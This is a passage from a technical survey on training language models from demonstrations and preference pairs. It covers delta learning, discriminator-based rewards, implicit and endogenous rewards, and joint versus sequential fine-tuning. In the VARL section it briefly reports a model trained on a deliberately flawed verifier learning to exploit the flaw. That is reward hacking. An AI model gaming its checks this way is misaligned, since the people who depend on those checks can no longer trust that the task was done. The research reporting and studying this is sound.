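So far the demonstrations have come from a stronger model or from people. A demonstration can also be worse than what the model already writes, and SFT on it then makes the model worse. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a demonstration could become useful data when paired with an even worse response.

UltraFeedback was filtered to remove every response from a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. Two Llama models were then trained on the remaining data, either with SFT on the chosen responses or with DPO on the pairs. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

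| Model | Before | SFT on the chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT on the chosen responses lowered the larger model's score by 7.8 points, while DPO with the same chosen responses raised it by 0.6. GPT-4 had scored these responses, but in another experiment Geng and colleagues used no judge. They took all the chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and all the rejected ones from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. DPO on these pairs raised the score of the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, from 57.2 to 63.4 on eleven benchmarks. Training on Tülu's official preference data, which used responses from much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge, raised it to 63.0.

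Training on preference pairs can push a model beyond both responses in each pair. In an artificial test, Llama 3.2 3B initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After SFT on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, making nearly every word a heading. These pairs favored more headings, and none included an example of too many. Reversing the pairs reduced the number to 1.1, while pairing responses with equal numbers of headings left it close to the original, at 6.1.

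UFT's update on a demonstration is a weighted SFT update, so a score of 1 on a three-heading response would make the model more likely to write three headings. That score marks the response as excellent, whereas a preference pair marks it only as better than the other response, which can be true even when both are poor.

The contrast still has to be useful. Training Tülu on pairs that preferred answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions made it worse. Both answers in such a pair were far better than anything Tülu would write, and DPO lowered the probability of both. Geng and colleagues suggest that Tülu was learning to avoid good behaviour. The labels were probably right on average, but a rejected response can still be worth imitating.

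### When the rejected response is the better one

A synthetic label is wrong whenever the model's sample is better than the demonstration, but training can tolerate some errors. When GPT-4o relabelled the 3B-over-1.5B pairs, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size rule's labels, so the mistakes did no visible damage. If every pair contributed equally to the update, labels that were 80.5% accurate would still move the model in the right direction, with a net effect of 0.805 − 0.195, or 61% of what perfect labels would give.

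Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier. Training raises the probability of one teacher's labels and lowers the probability of a worse teacher's labels. The difference between the teachers points towards the correct classifier even if both are worse than the student, and in high dimensions their mistakes are mostly unrelated to the student's. Under mild conditions, the student improves if training stops before the student learns the teachers' errors.

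If the model's own responses are better on average than the demonstrations, training it to prefer the demonstrations pushes it toward worse responses. Geng and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B. Training it to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered the score from 63.9 to 63.2. SPIN would do the same as this second setup if its demonstrations came from a weaker model.

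A more awkward case lies between these, where samples and demonstrations are equally good. Their errors then cancel out across the pairs, which carry no net information about quality. The pairs still teach style, because a habit that distinguishes the two sources appears in nearly every pair. If every demonstration opens with a greeting and no sample does, each pair pushes the model towards greetings, whichever answer is better.

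Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured the damage from treating a model's correct mathematics solutions as negatives. Their method, R-AIRL, trains a discriminator on worked solutions and uses it as the reward. When they labelled every expert solution positive and every model sample negative, Qwen2.5 3B solved 31% of GSM8K problems. When they instead labelled a sample positive if its final answer matched the demonstration's, accuracy rose to 56%, and the correlation between the reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47. Adding expert solutions with deliberate errors as negatives raised the correlation to 0.54, since the discriminator could no longer rely on the expert's style.

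With these repairs, the simplest version of R-AIRL, which scores only the end of each solution, beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. The gains were 14 to 16 points on GSM8K but less than 2 points in the four wins on medical and general science questions. On GSM8K, the demonstration contains the correct final answer, so matching it is much the same as checking against an answer key, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as needing no external verifier. This kind of check isn't available for essays or advice, which have no final answer to match.

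Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use a discriminator to teach style and a separate check, such as a set of unit tests, to enforce correctness. In their method, VARL, a response that fails the check gets no reward. The reward for a response that passes is the discriminator's estimate of how likely it is that a human wrote it. They tested VARL on 22,000 buggy programs with human fixes. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as the human ones. Training on the unit tests alone reached a similar accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite the program from scratch, despite an instruction not to.

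Training with the discriminator's reward alone produced small, human-looking edits but didn't improve accuracy. Damani and colleagues point out that the discriminator would have served as a verifier if correctness had been easy to learn from the demonstrations. The result is some of the clearest evidence that, at this scale, the discriminator learned from the demonstrations what human fixes look like, but not which ones work. Every demonstration shows the size of an edit, but judging whether a fix works requires understanding the program.

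The style signal can still protect against a flawed verifier. On a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed verifier, a model trained on the verifier alone learned to exploit the flaw. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% with little exploitation, because the exploits didn't look like human solutions.

### When the model gets close to the demonstrations

If training works, the model's samples come to resemble the demonstrations, and the contrast between them fades. With unlimited data, the best possible discriminator gives a response the score μ/(μ + π), where μ is its probability among demonstrations and π is its probability under the model. When the two are equal for all responses, every response scores 0.5 and earns the same reward, so in principle training stops by itself.

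DPO with saved samples generally has a different stopping point. Wiliński and colleagues note that the best score for such pairs follows the log of μ/ν, where ν is the distribution of the saved samples. If the samples came from the reference model, setting the implicit reward equal to this score gives a best model proportional to

π_ref · (μ/π_ref)^(1/β).

At β = 1 this is exactly μ. At β = 0.5, the value in the PARED comparison, it is μ²/π_ref, which overshoots μ. In the toy prompt, the experts write the three responses 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the reference model writes them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. The optimal model at β = 0.5 writes them 85%, 14% and 1% of the time. Smaller values of β overshoot further. The overshoot helps if the experts differ from the model mainly in quality, and does harm if they differ mainly in style. Real training usually stops long before this optimum,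 so the learning rate and the number of steps matter as much as β.

Refitting the discriminator avoids the overshoot in theory, but the discriminator has little difference to learn from when the model's samples resemble the demonstrations. After SFT on the GPT-5.1 answers, PARED's discriminator ranked a demonstration above a sample only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Coefficients fitted at that point must be largely noise, which probably explains why the frozen reward failed so badly after SFT. The frozen reward did not produce the same growth in length when training started from the Instruct model, where the discriminator's initial accuracy was 83%.

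PARED's best result is also hard to describe as closer imitation of the demonstrations. During training after SFT, a measure of the distance between the features of the model's samples and those of the demonstrations rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236, yet the model's judged win rate against the Instruct model ended higher than SFT's. The gain may have come from the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings in the reward, or the judge may have preferred the somewhat longer answers.

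The checkpoint reward weakens in a similar way. Li and colleagues at Monash found that a checkpoint from about halfway through SFT worked best as the baseline. A checkpoint from near the end is almost identical to the final model, so the differences in log-probability between them are small and noisy.

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) set out to teach a model to reason from demonstrations that contain only answers. In their first design, a critic classified each answer on its own as written by an expert or by the model. As the model improved, the critic's classifications and the rewards based on them became random, which made training unstable.

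RARO's solution is to show the critic both answers to the same question and let it declare a tie. A tie earns the critic and the model a fixed partial reward, so neither's reward depends on a random guess when the answers are equally good. One language model fills both roles and reasons before it answers or judges. Its training also reuses old pairs so that the critic can still recognise earlier mistakes.

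RARO beat the best verifier-free baseline by 13.7 points on a number puzzle with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and by 8.2 points on harder mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter one. In poetry, with GPT-5 as the judge, RARO's win rate against the expert poems was 19.1 points higher than the best baseline's. The baselines included SFT and three rounds of DPO that always used the expert's answer as the chosen response.

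SPIN labels the model's answer as worse even when it is equivalent to the expert's, while RARO's critic can call a tie. Cai and colleagues at Together AI found that this option was crucial to performance. In mathematics, the critic can also check whether the model's result agrees with the expert's, which it can't do in poetry.

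## Tests of whether the learned reward ranks responses correctly

A model trained on a learned reward can improve even if the reward measures quality poorly, because training may only make the model more consistent or teach it a format that scores well on the benchmark. A more direct test is to score pairs of responses that people or a judge model have already compared, and count how often the better response gets the higher reward.

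### Ranking accuracy

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines ranking accuracy as the share of unseen preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 50%, and so does a reward that is the same for every response. On 1,000 pairs, guessing will usually land within 3 percentage points of 50%. An accuracy far below this range means the reward has learned something that conflicts with the preference judgements.

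Ranking accuracy, like DPO's loss, is unaffected by any offset in the reward that depends only on the prompt. A reward can therefore reach 100% ranking accuracy and still be unsuitable as a source of absolute scores for UFT.

Two benchmarks supply most of the pairs. RewardBench covers chat, a harder set of chat pairs, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench also varies response style, so that the better response has more elaborate formatting in the easy pairs and the worse response does in the hard pairs.

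### A reward read from a model's logits

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim for rewards without preference data. They argue that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward model, which they call the endogenous reward. Their construction again treats the logits as Q, so each token's reward is Q(s, a) − V(s′). When these rewards are summed over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving log π(y | x) + V(x). Since V(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, the endogenous reward ranks responses by log-probability alone, with no reference model, and so favours short answers.

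Li and colleagues at Nanjing tested a different version, which multiplies each token's reward by a weight that shrinks along the response. On RM-Bench the weight falls by 7% per token until it reaches a floor of 0.03, so the first 49 tokens of a 500-token answer carry about half the total weight. The discount reduces the bias towards short answers, but the values no longer cancel, so the reward depends on V at every position. Next-token training leaves V free to shift by a constant, and the Fudan estimate of V has the same weakness.

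The table gives RM-Bench accuracy in per cent. Skywork and Nemotron are reward models trained on preference data. The last three rows use Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which also supplies the endogenous reward, as a judge.

| Reward | Easy | Normal | Hard | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 86.9 | 74.4 | 49.4 | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
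| Skywork 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron 340B | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 69.5 |
| Judge, yes or no | 70.7 | 65.3 | 57.8 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |
| Judge, comparing two | 70.3 | 62.3 | 51.7 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 61.4 |
| Judge, score from 1 to 10 | 57.7 | 43.8 | 57.7 | 42.7 | 29.8 | 15.5 | 75.5 | 44.2 |

A reward that needed no further training matches two dedicated reward models on average. Most of its advantage comes from chat. It is a little above chance on mathematics and code. On the hard pairs, where style favors the worse response, it is at chance, and Skywork does no better.

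The comparison with the judges is less convincing. One judge gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10, so it will often give both responses the same score. Its 15.5% on code is far worse than guessing, so the test probably counted ties as errors instead of as half correct. On Multifaceted-Bench, a collection of pairs with varied user preferences, the endogenous reward averaged 59.3% and the judge that compares two responses averaged 56.9%.

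The bigger problem is that Li and colleagues took logits from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which had already undergone preference training. Some of the 70.2% accuracy may come from preference data, so it doesn't show what next-token prediction teaches. Running the same test on the pretrained model, and again after SFT alone, would separate the contributions. Li and colleagues also used different discount settings for different benchmarks. If they chose those settings by accuracy on the same benchmarks, the scores are somewhat too high.

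The system prompt has a large effect on the ranking. Li and colleagues tested the reward on pairs that reflect the preferences of different professions. On the academic pairs, accuracy was 76.9% with an instruction written for academics and 30.4% with one written for entertainment. Users can therefore steer the reward, but they still have to specify what counts as a good response, because the reward measures how well a response suits the instruction.

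Their theoretical guarantee doesn't fill the gap. It bounds the error in predicted preferences by half the response length times the largest difference in log-probability between the model and the expert on any token. For a 500-token response, the bound is informative only if that difference is below 0.004 nats on every token. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also lists near-optimal expert demonstrations among the assumptions, which is a poor description of text scraped from the web.

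Li and colleagues trained a base model, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, with reinforcement learning on its own endogenous reward, which raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. In their example, the model drifts into nonsense and Python code before training and gives a short, clear solution afterward. Making likely text more likely would fix that sort of rambling even if the reward did not rank correct solutions above incorrect ones.

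### A separate reward model trained on demonstrations

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, train an explicit reward model, separate from the model that writes the responses. In each round, as in RFT, the reward model learns to score UltraChat demonstrations above the current model's answers, and that model is then trained on the updated reward. They started from a public Mistral 7B model that had been through SFT. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in per cent, with SPIN's implicit reward for comparison.

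| Reward | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.3 | 50.1 | 62.2 | 74.1 | 55.9 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 61.7 | 26.8 | 43.8 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 22.4 | 52.1 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 38.9 |
| Separate reward model, round 1 | 83.4 | 58.6 | 50.2 | 81.7 | 68.5 |
| Separate reward model, round 2 | 79.6 | 62.7 | 48.9 | 87.9 | 69.8 |

This is the best direct evidence that demonstrations can teach a ranking that carries over to other people's preference pairs. Average accuracy rose by 14 points even though no one had judged the rejected responses. That accuracy is still far below what training on preference data can achieve. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists an average of 93.1% for the same Skywork 8B model that scored 70.1% on RM-Bench.

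Safety accuracy fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, which is no better than guessing. A likely reason is that the UltraChat answer and the model's own answer both usually comply with the request, so the pairs contain little information about when to refuse. The model trained on this reward still improved from 5.37 to 6.60 on MT-Bench, so that improvement alone would not have revealed the safety problem.

SPIN's accuracy of 38.9% is low enough that reversing its rankings would improve them. But this is weak evidence against implicit rewards in general, because the second round of SPIN seems to have damaged the model, whose MT-Bench score dropped from 6.16 to 3.29.

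Zeng and colleagues also tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts, where a 1-billion-parameter reward model became more accurate on human comparisons over successive rounds. But the demonstrations came from a 6.9-billion-parameter model that had been trained on human preferences for the same task. The experiment therefore shows that demonstrations can pass on a reward learned from preferences, but not that ordinary demonstrations contain one.

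A reward that accurately ranks pairs from different sources may also be of limited use for choosing among one model's answers, as PARED's was.

### Agreement between models

Wang and colleagues at Fudan compared models with each other instead of with human judgements. In the test described earlier, each model ranked steps from solutions to MATH-500 problems by their estimated value. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was close to 1 among the four copies of Llama 3 trained on quarters of UltraChat.

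Zephyr was also trained on UltraChat, but its ordering agreed much better with Llama 3 Instruct's than with those of the UltraChat copies. Wang and colleagues do not explain this. One possible reason is that Zephyr and Llama 3 Instruct had both received preference training, while the four copies had not. If so, preference data may change the ordering in a way that demonstrations alone do not.

Agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy because models can make the same mistake. Suppose every model gives a higher value to steps near the start of a solution, whether or not they are correct. Their orderings would agree perfectly but could still be only 50% accurate at picking out correct steps. Human judgements or an answer key can expose such a shared bias. MATH-500 has an answer key, so Wang and colleagues could have checked whether the steps in solutions that reach the right answer have higher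 values.

Their other test does use human or model judgments of response pairs. They computed the DPO loss on annotated pairs from AlpacaEval at several points during SFT, and checkpoints with a lower loss also did better on the benchmark. This is closer to a test of the reward, but a lower loss doesn't always mean higher accuracy. If the chosen response's reward is higher by 0.1 in every pair, accuracy is 100% and the loss is 0.64. If it is higher by 3 in three-quarters of the pairs and lower by 1 in the rest, accuracy drops to 75%, but the loss falls to 0.36.

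The checkpoints also come from one training process, so benchmark scores and the fit to AlpacaEval's preferred style could both improve just because the model had trained for longer. Measuring ranking accuracy at each checkpoint on pairs from another benchmark would be more informative.

### Implicit and explicit rewards trained on the same pairs

An implicit reward may rank new responses poorly even when it is trained on real preference pairs. Razin and colleagues trained two kinds of reward using the same pairs, loss and starting models. The implicit reward is the log-ratio from DPO. The explicit reward comes from a linear head, a small added layer that turns the network's internal representation of the whole response into one number. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

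| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Unseen UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Unseen RewardMATH pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

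The implicit reward trained on RewardMATH ranks unseen pairs from that dataset almost perfectly but falls to chance on another set of mathematics pairs, which the explicit reward ranks well. When the rewards are trained on UltraFeedback and tested on mathematics and code, the implicit reward is 10 points better, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. When they are trained on mathematics and tested on chat and code, neither works.

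In a smaller experiment to isolate the effect of wording, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained both the explicit and the implicit reward to prefer agreement. Both reached 100% accuracy on the original responses. On paraphrases, the explicit reward stayed at 100%, while the implicit reward fell to about 2%, which means it ranked nearly every pair backwards.

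Razin and colleagues found that a model can learn to verify responses without learning to generate them. This is evidence against the popular explanation that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the same model must also generate good responses. They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward identified valid cycles with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit reward's 98.0%, but its model couldn't generate any.

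### Why wording matters so much

Razin and colleagues propose competition between tokens as the mechanism. When an explicit reward is trained, each step changes a new response's reward according to how similar that response's representation is to those of the chosen and rejected responses. If "Sure" and "Yes" have similar representations, raising the reward of one also raises the reward of the other. An implicit reward, however, is computed from token probabilities, which must sum to one, so raising the probability of "Yes" takes probability from "Sure".

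This example uses a prompt with four possible one-word answers and assumes that training changes only the logits. The table shows how fast each answer's log-probability starts to change, per unit of step size. One column is for a preference pair that ranks "Yes" above "No", and the other is for SFT on "Yes" alone.

| Answer | Probability before | Pair: "Yes" over "No" | Demonstration: "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
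| Yes | 0.4 | +0.70 | +0.54 |
| Sure | 0.4 | −0.30 | −0.46 |
| No | 0.1 | −1.30 | −0.16 |
| Nope | 0.1 | −0.30 | −0.16 |

After training on the pair, "Sure" and "Nope" have the same implicit reward, although one means yes and the other means no. This is an instance of a theorem by Razin and colleagues, who prove that an implicit reward has an accuracy of exactly 50% on responses made of unseen tokens if the representations stay fixed and all responses are one token long. In practice, training also updates the representations and responses are longer, but the weakness persists in the experiments.

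Training on the demonstration alone does worse than training on the pair. It leaves "Sure" with a lower implicit reward than "No", because SFT takes the most probability from the strongest competitor, which is often a good paraphrase of the demonstration. Training on the pair at least pushes "No" down explicitly. Demonstrations leave the ranking of unseen responses undetermined, and here the arbitrary order is wrong. This is a reason to expect implicit rewards learned only from demonstrations, including UFT's, to be at least as sensitive to wording as those in the experiments by Razin and colleagues, who tested only rewards trained on pairs.

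The endogenous reward avoids this error because it has no reference model. After a small step, "Sure" still has a higher log-probability than "No". But that order comes from the model's earlier training and would have been the same without the demonstration. A separate reward model, like the one Zeng and colleagues trained, avoids the competition because it can raise the rewards of both "Yes" and "Sure".

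Length is another surface feature that affects implicit rewards. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model to rank several of its own answers to each prompt. The highest-ranked answer was on average 1,031 characters longer than the lowest-ranked one. The model's preference data, UltraFeedback, has almost no such imbalance, so the bias wasn't simply copied from the pairs. Subtracting a small per-character penalty from the reward changed the average difference to −21 characters. Chen and colleagues still regarded the reward as an imperfect proxy for human preferences and mixed the original preference pairs back into later training.

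### Missing negatives and the assumption that replaces them

If a dataset contains only good examples, something has to stand in for the bad ones. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using user behaviour, such as copying an answer. "Implicit" here describes the feedback and is unrelated to log-ratios. Copying suggests that the user liked the answer, but a user who doesn't copy it may have disliked it, or may have liked it and had no reason to copy it.

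The ImplicitRM method assumes that a user copies an answer exactly when the user likes it and is inclined to act on it, so it doesn't allow for accidental copies or copies of bad answers. One small network estimates the probability of liking and another the probability of acting. Together they estimate how likely it is that each uncopied answer was good, and the reward model trains on those estimates instead of treating every uncopied answer as bad.

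Wang and co-authors, including researchers at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, prove that this training loss is unbiased, but only if the estimated probabilities are the true ones. That is a strong condition. Suppose users copy a certain kind of answer 20% of the time. Perhaps 80% like it and a quarter of those copy it, or perhaps 40% like it and half of those copy it. The chance that a user liked an uncopied answer is 75% in the first case and only 25% in the second. The copying data are identical in both cases, so the design of the two networks or information from outside the data has to distinguish them.

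ImplicitRM did clearly better than treating uncopied answers as bad. Wang and colleagues measured R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward predicts, so the results aren't comparable with ranking accuracies. R² rose from 0.12 to 0.31 on HelpSteer, from 0.15 to 0.52 on UltraFeedback, and from 0.55 to 0.79 on a safety dataset. They simulated the feedback from existing ratings using the method's own model of copying, so these tests can't show whether real users behave that way. The default version also builds on a frozen reward model already trained on preferences, though the gains on the safety data were just as large when the method was built on ordinary language models.

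The same gap is more extreme in instruction-tuning data. A response may be absent because it is bad or because nobody happened to write it, but training that uses the model's own samples as rejected responses treats absence as a sign of poor quality. Applying ImplicitRM's correction requires knowing how likely a good response is to be in the dataset. With one demonstration per prompt, that probability is close to zero for almost every good response, so a response's absence provides almost no evidence about its quality.

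## Experiments comparing one joint stage with two separate stages

Developers usually run SFT on demonstrations first, and the preference training that follows can undo part of it. Joint training uses both kinds of data throughout. It doesn't require scores for the demonstrations, because a single stage can apply the SFT loss to demonstrations and the DPO loss to preference pairs.

### Why the last stage wins

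Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, prove that training in turn can be suboptimal. Their yardstick is a weighted sum of the two losses,

λ · (DPO loss) + (1 − λ) · (SFT loss),

where λ lies between 0 and 1. For some datasets, DPO followed by SFT leaves this sum above its minimum by an amount that doesn't shrink, however long the two stages run.

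The proof uses one preference pair, one demonstration and a model with one adjustable weight θ. The DPO loss is log(1 + exp(θ/2 + 5)), which falls as θ decreases, and the SFT loss is log(1 + exp(−θ/2)), which falls as θ increases.

| θ | DPO loss | SFT loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.01 | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| −10 | 0.69 | 5.01 | 2.85 |
| −5 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| 0 | 5.01 | 0.69 | 2.85 |
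| 10 | 10.00 | 0.01 | 5.00 |

With equal weights, the average of the two losses is lowest at θ = −5. A long DPO stage pushes θ far below −5. SFT then raises it past −5 and past 0, and θ keeps rising because the SFT loss has no minimum at any finite θ. For θ ≥ 0, the average loss is at least 0.27 above its minimum.

On its way up, though, θ passes through −5, so stopping the SFT stage there would have reached the joint optimum. The theorem excludes this case because it requires both stages to be equally long and "sufficiently large". With more weights, the second stage may not pass through the optimum. Fernando and colleagues also give a two-weight example in which some settings are good for both losses, but sequential training ends up elsewhere.

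The theorem has other limits. It treats the model as a softmax over fixed features, as if only the output layer were trained. It covers DPO followed by SFT, which happens when someone fine-tunes an already aligned model, but not the usual order of SFT followed by DPO. The data are also constructed to conflict. Fernando and colleagues looked for similar conflicts between two real datasets by comparing the most similar prompts across them, along with their answers. They found signs of inconsistency but acknowledge that this evidence is less conclusive than the constructed case.

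The weighted sum of the two losses may also be an unfair measure for this comparison, because joint training minimises it directly and sequential training does not. A developer who uses SFT to get the model answering questions, and preference training to improve the answers, may not mind if the SFT loss rises in the second stage. The theorem establishes that sequential training favours the last stage's objective, which is bad only if the first stage taught something worth keeping.

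### Alternating between two losses

Minimising the sum directly takes a lot of compute because each update processes both kinds of data and combines two gradients. Fernando and colleagues propose two algorithms that need less. One of them, ALRIGHT, takes a DPO step with probability λ at each update and an SFT step otherwise. The average step follows the gradient of the weighted sum. Under the same assumptions about the model, ALRIGHT's gap to the optimum shrinks roughly as log T/√T over T steps.

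MAXRIGHT measures how far each loss is above its best achievable value, weights the two gaps by λ and 1 − λ, and trains on the loss with the larger weighted gap. In the experiments, it measures both gaps only every ten steps to save memory. It also requires the two best values in advance, and estimating them takes two extra training runs.

Both algorithms train on demonstrations with the SFT loss, which uses no score or reference model, and neither relabels any data. These experiments therefore test joint training, but not UFT's assumption that a demonstration should receive a score of 1.

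Fernando and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with LoRA on 24,000 demonstrations written by GPT-4 and 6,000 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. In the sequential runs, they did SFT first and divided four passes between the two stages. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with reference answers from the preference data. The table gives the win rate in per cent, followed by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

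| Method | Mostly SFT (3 passes to 1, or λ = 0.25) | Equal (2 to 2, or λ = 0.5) | Mostly DPO (1 to 3, or λ = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.19 / 73.18 | 65.62 / 72.80 | 59.38 / 72.68 |
| Sum of both losses | 81.88 / 73.45 | 84.22 / 73.40 | 88.42 / 72.29 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.28 / 74.66 | 85.78 / 72.65 | 87.34 / 75.50 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.56 / 72.35 | 86.09 / 73.42 | 83.75 / 74.24 |

The difference in win rate is large for all three joint methods, but the MMLU results are much less clear. ALRIGHT's accuracy falls by 2 points and then rises by almost 3 as λ increases, which looks more like noise than a trade-off. The plain sum took up to 58% longer to train than the sequential runs, while the alternating methods added little training time.

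The sequential runs were at a clear disadvantage because Fernando and colleagues gave them no stopping rule, but stopped the joint runs once those reached a target set by an earlier ALRIGHT run. They also used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, for both losses, whereas Wang and colleagues at Fudan give 5 × 10⁻⁷ as the usual rate for DPO. LoRA generally tolerates higher rates than full training, so the two rates are only roughly comparable, but a pure DPO stage at 5 × 10⁻⁵ could easily overshoot. In a joint run, SFT steps would keep correcting the overshoot.

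Overshooting in DPO can't be the whole explanation, because the sequential run with only one pass of DPO had the lowest win rate. That run also had the most SFT, so the two effects are hard to separate. A win rate for SFT alone would show whether the DPO stage improved or damaged the model.

A smaller experiment with Pythia 1B supports the theorem's main idea more directly. The last stage of sequential training dominated in both orders. When DPO came first, the balance ended up favouring the SFT loss, even after five passes of DPO and one of SFT. When SFT came first, the sequential models reached a better DPO loss than the joint methods.

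The joint runs in the Llama experiment also involved a separate stage. Fernando and colleagues first ran SFT on the demonstrations to make DPO's reference model, a step that UFT omits.

### UFT against three sequential methods

Wang and colleagues at Salesforce merged 20,000 UltraChat demonstrations with 20,000 rated HelpSteer2 responses and trained on the mixture with UFT. For comparison, they took their best SFT model, which had been trained on the same demonstrations, and trained it further on HelpSteer2 with DPO, KTO or UNA. The results for Mistral 7B follow.

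| Training | Newer leaderboard | Older leaderboard | IFEval | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Average output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.61 | 60.93 | 23.22 | 3.15 | 0.31 | 6,554 |
| SFT only | 29.87 | 63.17 | 29.50 | 6.33 | 8.07 | 908 |
| SFT, then DPO | 29.09 | 62.84 | 26.64 | 4.81 | 1.05 | 5,654 |
| SFT, then KTO | 28.85 | 63.23 | 25.17 | 4.76 | 0.64 | 6,215 |
| SFT, then UNA | 29.16 | 63.02 | 26.82 | 5.24 | 1.34 | 4,945 |
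| UFT on both datasets | 32.81 | 64.34 | 46.03 | 6.78 | 8.28 | 1,317 |

On the newer leaderboard, UFT leads the best sequential method, SFT followed by UNA, by 3.65 points. Nearly 90% of that lead comes from IFEval, and on the other five benchmarks the lead averages only about half a point. The IFEval gain is too large to be due to chance, and it appears at every mixture ratio that Wang and colleagues tried. UFT is also well ahead on TruthfulQA, with 54.05 against at most 49.67.

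They ran the same comparison on Qwen 32B. (Their table labels three of the newer-leaderboard rows "Mistral", evidently by mistake.)

| Training | Newer leaderboard | Older leaderboard | IFEval | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Average output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.81 | 77.38 | 42.98 | 7.97 | 8.47 | 2,176 |
| SFT only | 48.88 | 77.91 | 47.48 | 7.85 | 8.34 | 2,800 |
| SFT, then DPO | 49.24 | 77.48 | 47.48 | 8.64 | 9.83 | 2,664 |
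| SFT, then KTO | 50.27 | 77.71 | 53.03 | 8.58 | 10.17 | 2,149 |
| SFT, then UNA | 51.13 | 79.58 | 57.33 | 8.57 | 13.75 | 1,328 |
| UFT on both datasets | 52.39 | 80.29 | 64.05 | 8.67 | 13.79 | 1,307 |

UFT's lead on the newer leaderboard is smaller here, at 1.26 points, and again comes mostly from IFEval. In conversation, UFT practically ties with SFT followed by UNA. This is the most useful comparison in the paper because UNA and UFT apply the same loss to the same ratings and differ mainly in when the model sees the demonstrations.

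The degradation that motivates UFT hardly appears in Qwen. SFT followed by UNA beats SFT alone on both leaderboards and both conversational benchmarks. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models suffer less from sequential training. That may be true, but this Qwen model could already hold a conversation before fine-tuning, so it had less to learn from UltraChat than Mistral did and less to forget during UNA.

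### Whether the Mistral baselines worked

Mistral's answers averaged 908 in length after SFT. After a second stage of DPO, KTO or UNA, they averaged about 5,000 to 6,200, close to the untrained model's 6,554. Every sequential model also scored between the untrained model and the SFT model on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval, IFEval and TruthfulQA. The second stage seems to have undone much of the effect of SFT, including the tendency to stop when the answer is finished.

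Wang and colleagues treat this problem as a consequence of aligning a model after SFT, but it could equally come from a fault in how the second stage was set up. All three preference methods failed in the same way despite their different losses, which suggests a shared cause, such as the learning rate, the handling of the SFT weights, or training text that lacked the end-of-answer marker. UFT used the same HelpSteer2 responses without this problem, but its UltraChat rows could have kept teaching the model when to stop. Checking whether the overlong answers are complete answers followed by rambling would quickly narrow down the cause.

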